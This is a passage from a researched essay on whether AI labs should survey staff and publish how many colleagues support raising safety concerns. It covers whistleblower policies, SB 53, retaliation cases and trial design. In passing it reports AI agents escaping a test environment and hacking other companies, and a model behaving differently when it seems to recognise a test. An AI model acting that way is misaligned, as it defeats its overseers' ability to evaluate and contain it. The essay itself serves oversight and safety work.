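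The other 90% or more may have disagreed with the statement, never seen it, worried about their careers or disliked signing things. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, which would make the list even less representative. So the share of Anthropic's staff who agree with the statement is at least about 9.8%, and could be far higher. But readers may mistake this minimum for an estimate. An engineer who had thought that 40% of her colleagues were worried might see the list and conclude that she had been too hopeful.

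We also don't know whether the statement corrected a misperception, because nobody seems to have asked staff beforehand how many colleagues they thought would agree. According to Willison (2026), the list grew from 1,134 signatures at the end of the first day, 28 July, to 1,324 by 2 August. Perhaps the 190 later signers had high thresholds and signed because they saw the other names. Or they may have first heard about the statement from the news. A week before publication, OpenAI had also disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, which must have worried many people who already judged their colleagues' views correctly.

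thezvi credits three decisions about the wording for getting so many people to agree. The organisers asked for preparation instead of action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "slow down", and didn't spell out the worst dangers. This let people with quite different views sign the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Vie McCoy signed too, but wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping." Nate Soares, who works at a research institute that wants much stronger action, complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's problems while signatories meant the end of humanity.

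ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a story from CNN's news wire, reported a request for tools as a demand to use them. A lab's survey result could be distorted in the same way, with "80% of us would welcome a question about a release" becoming "80% of us think the release is unsafe". The lab should therefore print the exact question next to the figure every time it cites the result.

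The most important difference from a release meeting is that the signatories were mostly agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's language. This backing probably made signing safer, but it also makes the signatures weaker evidence that staff would support a colleague who stood up to management.

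Axios also reports that Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism seven weeks earlier, so the company can't have gotten that idea from the statement. Nobody has shown that the statement caused any company's later safety decisions.

Other letters have asked more of the companies themselves. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, current and former staff asked AI companies to protect people who raise concerns. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* describes another, "We Will Not Be Divided", in which hundreds of employees urged their leaders to keep refusing Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. That request is far more specific than "pacing", so an executive would know what the staff wanted and an employee could tell whether the company had done it.

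### When few colleagues share the concern

The survey may show that a worried engineer really is in a small minority, and publishing that result, though accurate, can reduce the number of people who speak up about a possible danger. If the four objectors with thresholds of 3, 3, 4 and 5 had each expected five others to object, all four would have spoken. From the published figure, each would learn that there are only three others, and the two with thresholds of 4 and 5 would fall silent.

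A lab might be tempted to keep a result like that to itself. But staff will remember filling in the survey. Suppose they think a welcome result and an unwelcome one are equally likely, that the lab would publish only a welcome one, and that one survey in ten never gets finished for some dull reason. If no result appears, the chance that it was unwelcome is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 91\%$$

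If a lab withholds unfavorable survey results, staff learn about them anyway and have good reason to distrust the next good news it publishes. Asking twenty questions and publishing only the three most flattering answers has much the same effect once someone remembers the other seventeen questions.

The lab can avoid this by deciding what to publish before it sees any answers. It could still keep some results secret. For example, it might promise always to publish how many people would welcome an objection, and never to publish how many object to a particular release. Staff couldn't infer anything from the missing number, because the lab would have withheld it whatever it was. An outsider who holds the data could check that the lab keeps its promise. The drawback is that if seven people in ten objected to a release, the survey wouldn't tell them that most of their colleagues did too. Nobody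 knows how often worried staff are a hidden majority, so it's unclear whether the policy is worth this drawback.

If the lab publishes the number of objectors, it should also publish the number of people who want to hear objections: "Two of the twelve people on this release have doubts, and ten of the twelve want to hear them before Friday." The two then know that they are outnumbered, but also that most of their colleagues want them to speak. It would also help to show how opinions vary, because a bare "10 to 2" would hide it if, say, four of the ten were unsure.

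Sometimes both figures will be low, meaning that few staff share the concern and few would thank anyone for raising it. In that case there is no misperceived norm to correct, and publishing the figures will confirm what the worried staff feared. There is still a decent case for publishing, because it would be cruel to let them find out by speaking up and getting no support. The lab's leaders certainly need to see the result, since no message to staff will fix the problem.

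A large majority can also be wrong. In the climate trial, sceptics who learned what most Americans do gave more money, apparently because they moved towards the majority. The same effect would push an engineer who correctly thinks a model is dangerous towards a majority who think it is safe.

How much she should defer to her colleagues depends on how they reached their opinions. Suppose that safe and unsafe are equally likely to begin with, and that anyone who studies the test results judges correctly 70% of the time. If ten people study them independently, and $a$ say the model is safe while $b$ say it isn't, the odds that it is safe are

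$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{a-b}$$

If all ten people read the results and eight think the model is safe, the odds that it is safe are about 161 to 1, and the two dissenters should probably worry less. But suppose only three people read the results. Two thought the model was unsafe, one thought it was safe, and the other seven adopted that one person's view. The seven add no information, so the evidence is one judgment against two, and there is a 70% chance that the model is unsafe. In both cases the lab could truthfully announce that 80% of the team thinks the model is safe.

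The survey should therefore ask people whether they have looked at the evidence themselves. "Two of the three people who read the transcripts object" is far more useful than "80% are confident". But it also nearly identifies the two, so the lab should ask them before publishing it. The lab could instead publish their reasons without any numbers. If they object that the model behaved differently when it seemed to recognise a test, colleagues can check whether that happened.

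The lab should also collect staff concerns before it publishes the figure. If staff see that 80% of their colleagues are confident and only then get a form for raising concerns, some will decide that their own aren't worth mentioning.

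## Protecting those who speak and answering what they raise

Suppose the correction works, and the engineer tells the release lead about the test result that bothers her, partly because she has read that 48 of 60 colleagues would think well of her for it. If she then gets a poor performance review, or hears nothing more about the test, her colleagues will notice and have good reason to ignore the lab's next survey. The lab will also have persuaded her to take a risk she would otherwise have avoided.

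When more people speak, a lab has more chances to treat someone badly. If each person who raises a concern has a 5% chance of suffering for it, and ten people speak in a year, there is a 40% chance that at least one suffers. If a correction raises the number of people who speak to 20, that chance is 64%.

### What should be in place first

Before a lab publishes a correction, it should have a reporting channel that staff know about, protection from retaliation, a named person who must reply to concerns, and a record of what happened after earlier ones.

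A lab could easily check whether staff know the reporting channel by asking 20 people at random where they would take a concern about their own manager. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) interviewed current and former insiders for its campaign page, *AI Companies*, and found that a large share didn't know of or understand their company's reporting system. One person found it uncomfortable even to ask. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken training on how to report, which a lab can prevent from singling anyone out by training everyone. AIWI gives no percentages, so its interviews show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

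The reply to a safety concern has to arrive before the decision it concerns, so a promise to respond within 30 days doesn't help if the model is due out on Friday. It should come from someone who can delay the release or go straight to a person who can. The release lead shouldn't be the only judge, because she would be assessing her own work. Whoever replies can disagree with the engineer who raised the concern. "We ran the test four more times and couldn't reproduce the result" is a good answer, and the engineer can check it.

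The record matters because staff usually hear only about the cases that end badly. Suppose a company fires someone soon after she objects to a launch, and says the firing was unrelated. A company that never retaliates might still fire 1% of objectors within a few months for other reasons, while one that retaliates might fire 10%. An employee who knows of no other objectors, and who had put the chance that her company retaliates at 20%, should now put it at about 71%.

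But if 100 people objected that year, even a company that never retaliates would have about a 63% chance of firing at least one of them. Learning only that it had fired at least one should raise her estimate from 20% to about 28%. To make that adjustment, she needs to know about the other objectors. A yearly report could tell her how many people raised concerns, what the lab changed, and how many of those people still worked there. If it showed that ten of the hundred had lost their jobs, she would be right to worry.

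### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage.

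The following month, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

OpenAI has since dropped the exit terms. It told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working to reduce risks from advanced technology, that it now uses non-disparagement clauses only where both sides agree not to criticise each other. According to OpenAI (2026), its confidentiality agreements still forbid staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

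### Reporting policies in late 2026

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes fraud and deliberate breaches of safety policy. Someone who reports it should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people. Thirty to 45 days after some cases, including those about retaliation, the company may check on the person who made the report.

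An engineer with a strange test result would usually have a safety concern, not evidence of misconduct. OpenAI encourages her to raise it through normal discussion first. She can also take it at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, where she can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the company. Compliance and subject experts then consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. They can also conclude that the decision was properly made and take no further action. OpenAI promises to tell her when the review ends, but the policy sets no deadline for doing so. OpenAI doesn't regard the review as a formal investigation.

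It makes sense not to treat every disputed judgement as an offence. But the engineer may already know that the right people looked at the test. She is complaining that they reached the wrong answer, and the policy gives her no right of appeal.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) nevertheless calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to manage dangerous capabilities, but keeps its broader whistleblowing policy internal. Google and Meta publish codes of conduct with instructions for staff on raising concerns, and Meta has told the Future of Life Institute that it is developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks.

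The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points. The table shows the average for five companies and their scores for how they investigate reports and how they check that the system works.

| Company | Full policy public? | Overall | Investigations | Checking the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | 3 | 0 |
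| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 6 | 0 |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are rough. A zero can mean that the institute found no information. Google scored well without publishing a full policy because the institute counted what the company told it. At least one score looks wrong, since OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way contact even though its policy describes it.

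The last column is the most worrying for a lab that plans a correction. Meta earned its 2 for training staff, and no company scored anything for tracking outcomes such as retaliation or the satisfaction of people who report. AIWI says that none of the major AI companies publishes such measures. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study it cites published statistics on whistleblowing cases. An AI lab that wants to show its staff that earlier objectors came to no harm would have to start collecting the evidence.

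### Disputed cases of retaliation

The institute's reviewers found that several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had track records that didn't match their policies. The companies dispute much of this.

The closest case to a disagreement over a release is OpenAI's firing of the executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns within the previous few weeks. The launch was a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation, and that staff who remain will draw their own conclusions.

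An engineer at Google DeepMind claims the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired him for expressing opinions. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she broke a non-disparagement agreement. The institute knew of no publicly reported case at Anthropic since the summer of 2025.

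An accusation of retaliation doesn't prove that it happened. A London tribunal dismissed all the claims of a Google sales employee who said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. But public cases miss the kind of punishment that staff may fear most. One insider told AIWI to expect "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A lab could look for these by comparing the pay, ratings and promotions of people who raised concerns openly with those of similar colleagues who didn't.

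AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show which route is safer. If 95% of people report internally, they could make up most retaliation cases even if reporting to a regulator is more dangerous for each person. AIWI also cites American securities regulators, who found that three quarters of the whistleblowers they rewarded had first tried to raise the problem internally.

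### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI company staff since 1 January 2026. Under the section reproduced by FindLaw, a developer of the most powerful models may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's transparency rules for these developers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists, and may report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Company contracts may not prevent these reports.

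If she sues, she must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention monthly updates or quarterly sharing, though the company may do both.

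SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could read this definition to cover anyone who works on information security, or to cover only part of a safety team. The law does not protect contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

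The danger also has to be very large. A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A test suggesting that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen might well qualify. A test suggesting that it gives thousands of patients bad medical advice would not, however many of them died. (Any employee, covered or not, has separate protection for reporting a violation of the law.)

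LawAI found another gap that affects employees who are unsure of their evidence. An employee can use the anonymous channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. If she reports a hunch and her name leaks, she may have no claim under this section even though she used the channel as intended. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the main deterrent is the risk of a lawsuit.

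SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who confides in ordinary colleagues or an outside survey team, because neither is on its list of people she may report to. Those conversations are how staff would find out what their colleagues think. A lab that invites written comments in a survey should therefore promise in writing to protect the people who make them.

The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, with effect from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office has also accepted anonymous reports through an online tool since November 2025. The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.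 But a puzzling test result isn't in itself a breach of the AI Act. Google DeepMind's staff in London generally have to rely on British law, because Britain has left the EU and SB 53 applies to employment under Californian law.

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would prohibit employers from discriminating against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. It was still there in June 2026, when Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed one cosponsor among the committee's 23 members. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

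Congress could also weaken California's whistleblower protections. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a June proposal to suspend state laws on AI development, though House Democrats rejected it within hours. The proposal's effect on SB 53's whistleblower section would depend on which laws the final text covered. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, yet Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53.

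By 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These summaries will provide a small part of the missing record.

### A European code that mentions staff surveys

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The measure lists examples of what would indicate one, such as telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year, letting staff challenge decisions about serious risks, and acting on internal reports. Another is an anonymous survey showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns about these risks, know the channels for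 doing so, and understand the company's safety framework.

These are examples, so a company can sign the Code without running a survey. The Code also doesn't call for asking staff what they believe about their colleagues, or for sharing the results with staff. But a company that runs the survey could add one question: "What percentage of your colleagues do you think said they were comfortable?" It would then know whether it had a misperceived norm to correct.

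The Future of Life Institute's standard is that at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and that there have been no credible retaliation cases in the past two years. As with any company-wide figure, a lab should also look at the survey results by team.

### When staff already debate the danger

Correcting misperceived norms may help little if staff already know their colleagues are worried. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several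 said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also cited delays in training a recent model while Anthropic improved security.

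Two dozen sources can't show what thousands of employees think, and people who talk to a reporter may be unusually worried. Some may also have said things to Axios that they wouldn't say in a meeting. But if the debate is as open as the sources describe, the larger obstacle is probably how leaders respond to concerns they have already heard.

Leaders and staff could also have misjudged each other. Sam Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." Staff who think leaders don't care about safety may be wrong, or they may have noticed that leaders' actions don't match their public statements.

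A lab could find out by asking its executives to guess what share of staff think the next model is safe to release. If they guess 80% and the true figure is 45%, the executives are the ones who need correcting. If they guess 45%, they already know most staff don't think it is safe, and telling them won't help. In that case the lab needs someone who can stop a release without the executives' permission. The institute says it is unclear who could do that at Google DeepMind, and has urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

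### Whether visible opinion changes leaders' decisions

Publishing staff opinion might change leaders' decisions even if nobody raises more concerns. AI labs compete fiercely for researchers, so an executive who learns that most of their own researchers oppose a launch may delay it to keep them.

There is some evidence that this can happen. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company decided not to renew it. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just fired, and he returned within days. But those employees had been offered jobs at Microsoft and had a financial interest in the outcome, whereas staff who ask for a delay may be asking for something that lowers the value of their own shares. Google's decision also didn't lead to a lasting change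 in policy, since the institute now lists Google DeepMind among the companies that have reversed earlier bans on military uses.

OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements is weaker evidence, because press coverage may have mattered more than staff opinion, and dropping a clause is much easier than delaying a model. "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't show whether staff opinion sways leaders, since leaders at both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Anthropic's training delay doesn't show this either. Dario Amodei said in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay, but he and his staff may have worried about the same things.

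Leaders could provide better evidence by giving an outside evaluator, before each survey, a written record of when they planned to release the model and with which safeguards. If they then repeatedly postponed launches that staff opposed, without new test results to explain the delay, and kept to schedule when staff were content, the survey would probably be part of the reason. Leaders might write down an unrealistically early date so that they could later seem to have listened. The evaluator should therefore compare that date with the schedule their teams were already working to.

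## Testing a correction inside an AI lab

If a lab shows a correction to all its staff at once and they raise twice as many concerns that quarter, the lab won't know whether the correction caused the increase. Staff might have been reacting to a news story or to a more worrying model the lab was building. To measure the correction's effect, the lab has to show it to some teams before others, and choose at random which teams see it first.

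*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) describes a similar trial with about 1,000 teams at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis. For six weeks in autumn 2021, managers of two thirds of the teams received emails encouraging regular one-to-one meetings. Half of these managers also got a page of advice about employees' personal needs, and the other half got a page about removing obstacles to employees' work. The remaining managers heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

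An outside firm surveyed staff before and after the trial, and gave the company only team averages, for teams with at least five replies. The advice about personal needs raised psychological safety within teams by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. It had no clear effect on whether people felt free to speak their minds across the company, which is closer to the outcome an AI lab would want. The trial didn't correct anyone's beliefs about colleagues, but a lab could borrow much of its procedure.

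### From baseline to follow-up

Suppose 2,000 people at a lab build, test or release models, in 200 teams of ten. Before asking them any questions, the lab and an outside research team write down who counts as staff, what they will measure and how they will analyse it, then post the plan on a public registry. The registry entry for the Sandoz/Novartis trial, *Psychological Safety and Engagement in Teams* (2021), has a citation date of 15 October, five weeks after the first emails went out. The date may only mark an update, but a lab whose staff already distrust it should leave no doubt that it registered its plan before the trial began.

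The baseline survey comes next. It takes ten minutes and asks people for their own views and their estimates of their colleagues' views. If the estimates are accurate, the trial stops there.

If there is a gap, the researchers randomly assign teams to see the correction now or in six months. They assign teams rather than individuals so that everyone in a release meeting has seen the same message and the figure can become common knowledge. They should assign teams that approve releases together as one unit.

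*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) advises recruiting people before teams are randomly assigned, because those who join afterwards may do so because of the group their team is in. It also suggests balancing the groups on factors such as size, location and the baseline result. The lab could sort teams into batches by department and by how badly members misjudged their colleagues, then randomly assign half the teams in each batch to receive the correction.

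The correction teams get a message saying that 80% of people who work on releases would think well of a colleague who asked for a delay over an uncertain test result, and that the average guess at this figure was 48%. The comparison teams get a message of the same length from the same sender, with a survey result about how many colleagues want shorter meetings. Both messages contain the same reporting form and the same promise of a reply.

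The comparison teams should get everything except the figure. At Sandoz/Novartis, only the managers who got the advice heard that the company wanted more psychological safety, so some of the improvement could have come from learning what senior management wanted. The drawback of equal treatment is that a form and a promise may help the comparison teams too, so the trial will measure only what the figure adds.

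After a week, the researchers check whether beliefs have changed. After six months they repeat the full survey, and the comparison teams get the figure. Everyone knows these dates from the start. The lab should depart from this timetable only if a comment in the baseline survey describes a serious danger in a model that is about to ship. The survey team must then pass the comment on at once, even if doing so disrupts the trial.

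A lab might begin with a few friendly teams to see whether people understand the message, but Hemming and Taljaard say a statistical test needs at least eight units, four in each group. There are 70 ways to choose four teams from eight, so even the most lopsided result has a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. With six teams there are only 20 ways to choose three, and the p-value can't fall below 0.10. Even a trial with eight teams would be fragile, and Hemming and Taljaard recommend special corrections for any trial with fewer than about 40 units.

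### What to count

No single measure will do, because each one can improve or worsen for reasons unrelated to the correction.

| Outcome | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | Distinct problems, whether staff used the form, a meeting or a message | A count of forms alone can fall because people have started speaking in meetings |
| Quality of concerns | Scores from two assessors who don't know which teams saw the correction | Assessors may mark down a sensible concern because it later proved wrong |
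| Time to reply | Share of concerns that got a reasoned answer before the decision | An average leaves out concerns that nobody ever answered |
| Near-miss reports | Events that could have caused harm but didn't, such as someone catching a model file on its way to the wrong server | A quiet quarter produces few, however willing staff are to report them |
| Security compliance | Overdue reviews and unneeded access rights in the lab's records | It may already be too high to rise much |
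| Planted exercises | Whether anyone raises a known flaw in a practice release | No real launch is at stake, so people may look braver than they are |

More reports aren't necessarily good news. If staff notice $N$ real problems, report a share $q$ of them, and also file $T$ trivial reports, the total is

$$R = Nq + T$$

Suppose staff notice 100 problems and report 20 of them, then file 30 reports the next quarter. They may have become more trusting and reported 30 of 100 problems. But they may also have noticed 150 problems and reported the same share as before, or added ten trivial complaints. According to Businessballs' *Building psychological safety*, Edmondson noticed in the 1990s that the best-performing hospital units reported more errors. A manager who judged those units by their error counts would have penalized the best ones.

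Random assignment deals with most of this problem, because both groups of teams should encounter about the same number of dangers. The assessors can then separate serious concerns from trivial ones.

A planted exercise goes further because the researchers know exactly what there was to report. An outside evaluator could prepare a practice release with a summary listing refusals for all 200 dangerous requests and a log recording only 188. The team reads the file and holds its usual meeting. Afterwards, each person privately says whether they spotted the mismatch. If seven people spotted it and nobody mentioned it, the team has a problem with silence. A norm correction won't help if nobody spotted it, because the problem is then inattention.

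The flaw should never go into the file for a real release, where it could cause a bad decision. Too many exercises may also teach people to treat every odd result as a test.

Researchers should observe the meeting as well as ask participants about it. In *Walking the Plank*, researchers staged a hazard that involved walking over a plank and recorded whether participants spoke up. About half did, but 19% of participants later misreported whether they had (95% confidence interval 10% to 28%). There is also no standard questionnaire. *Investigating voice in action teams*, a review of research on groups such as surgical and flight crews, counted 25 different self-report instruments, ranging from one question to 27.

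With six outcomes to choose from, the lab could easily fool itself. If the correction did nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant change. The plan should therefore name one main outcome in advance. (The Sandoz/Novartis papers illustrate why. The 2022 version found no significant effect on perceived innovativeness, while the abstract of a 2025 revision by Castro and colleagues reports an improvement. They may have had good reasons to change the analysis, but readers can't easily tell.)

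The researchers also have to measure second-order beliefs again at one week and at six months. Otherwise they can't tell a correction that nobody believed from one that people believed but didn't act on. But an employee who read "80%" last week can repeat that number without believing it. Asking her how many people in her next release meeting would support her would help, since she hasn't read that answer anywhere.

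The follow-up survey also needs to measure real support again, not just staff's guesses about it. If the average guess rises from 48% to 60% while real support falls from 80% to 60%, the average guess becomes accurate but the lab is worse off.

### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. For an outcome measured in standard deviations, each group then needs

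$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{d^2}$$

people, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. Halving the effect quadruples the number. For the share of people who do something, such as raising a concern, the formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares without and with the correction.

Both formulas assume that people are independent of each other. Teammates aren't, because they share a manager and have heard the same stories about what happens to people who complain. Ten answers from one team therefore contain less information than one answer from each of ten teams. To allow for this, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* multiplies the number by

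$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the team size and $\rho$ is the within-team correlation, or the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between teams. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45.

| Effect to detect | People per group if independent | People per group in teams of ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ = 0.2 | 392 | 570 | 1,140 |
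| $d$ = 0.14 | 800 | 1,160 | 2,320 |
| $d$ = 0.1 | 1,568 | 2,270 | 4,550 |
| Share raising a concern rises from 5% to 7% | 2,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |

The labs barely have enough employees for a trial to detect the smaller effects. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and Google DeepMind had 5,600 a year earlier (Woo, 2025, *Google DeepMind*). OpenAI had 4,500 in March and planned to have 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters couldn't verify (Palyekar, 2026, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026, FT reports*). To detect a $d$ of 0.1, Anthropic would need data from 86% of its employees, including sales and payroll staff. If the effect were only 0.01, as the pooled health studies suggest after adjustment, each group would need about 227,000 people in teams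 of ten, so no trial in these labs could detect it.

Survey nonresponse also shrinks the sample. At Sandoz/Novartis, 76% of staff answered the first team survey and 62% the second, and the main analysis included only 508 of the roughly 1,000 teams. If 62% of a lab's staff answered, a trial that measured outcomes by survey would need to start with about 6,400 people to detect a $d$ of 0.1. Using outcomes from the lab's own records avoids that loss.

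The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, and the required sample size depends heavily on it. Education trials in the health professions typically find correlations between 0.01 and 0.10. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care*, the plan for a workplace trial, uses 0.037, from a study of Italian public servants. It then gives a multiplier of 1.33 for teams of five, but its own formula yields 1.15, so a lab should double-check this step. In the furniture company Edmondson studied, however, 39% of the variation in answers about psychological safety came from differences between teams. A correlation of 0.39 would raise the multiplier to 4.5, and each group would need about 7,100 people. A lab should calculate the correlation from its own baseline survey once it has one.

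Planners can also misread published effects. Castro and colleagues' 1.8-point effect is 0.16 standard deviations of team averages, which vary less than individual scores. With teams of ten, the same effect is about 0.06 standard deviations of individual scores if the within-team correlation is 0.05, and about 0.11 if it is 0.39. At a correlation of 0.05, the trial would need about 6,100 people per group, but someone who put 0.16 straight into the formula would plan for 890.

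### Getting more out of fewer people

The easiest remedy is to use the baseline survey. If a team's average at the start has a correlation of 0.6 with its average at the end, adjusting for the starting point removes 36% of the unexplained variation. The number of people needed to detect a $d$ of 0.1 then falls from 2,270 per group to about 1,455. The outside survey firm can match results by team, so nobody has to link an individual's answers across surveys.

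A lab can also measure something more common than formal safety concerns. Before each release, it could ask everyone to write down their biggest doubt about it. Suppose 40% normally write something specific. If willingness to speak follows a bell curve, the shift that raises formal concerns from 5% to 7% would raise this figure to about 47%. Detecting that change would require about 870 people per group instead of 2,200, before adjusting for teams. But the lab would be measuring an easier act, since writing down a doubt takes much less courage than objecting in a meeting.

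Repeated exercises could test the harder one. Suppose somebody normally raises the planted flaw in half of all meetings, and the correction increases that to 65%. Each group would need about 166 teams with one exercise per team, or about 89 with three, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between a team's results. The lab with 200 teams could just manage the latter, although an improvement of 15 percentage points is a lot to hope for.

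If several labs ran the same trial, an outside researcher could pool the totals. Each lab would have to choose at random which of its own teams received the correction. If Anthropic gave everyone the correction and OpenAI gave it to no one, the trial would have one unit in each group, and any difference in results could come from other differences between the companies.

In a staggered rollout, 50 more teams might receive the correction every two months until everyone had it. Researchers could then compare each team with its own past, and staff may find this fairer than having half of them wait six months. Hemming and Taljaard warn that the analysis of such trials may assume that an intervention works at once and keeps working, but the effects of corrections often fade. The effect of a shocking test result halfway through could also be hard to separate from that of the rollout. Using two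 groups, with the second receiving the correction after six months, seems safer here.

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* covers the formulas for staggered rollouts, repeated measures, uneven team sizes and drop-out. According to the paper, these formulas depend on estimates that trials rarely publish. A lab that publishes the correlations from its trial could remove much of the guesswork from planning the next one.

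### When teams talk to each other

People at a lab talk to colleagues on other teams, so some of the comparison teams will hear the figure, which will make the correction look weaker than it is. If the comparison teams get 30% of the effect, a true effect of 0.1 will look like 0.07, and the sample needed in each group will rise from 2,270 to about 4,600.

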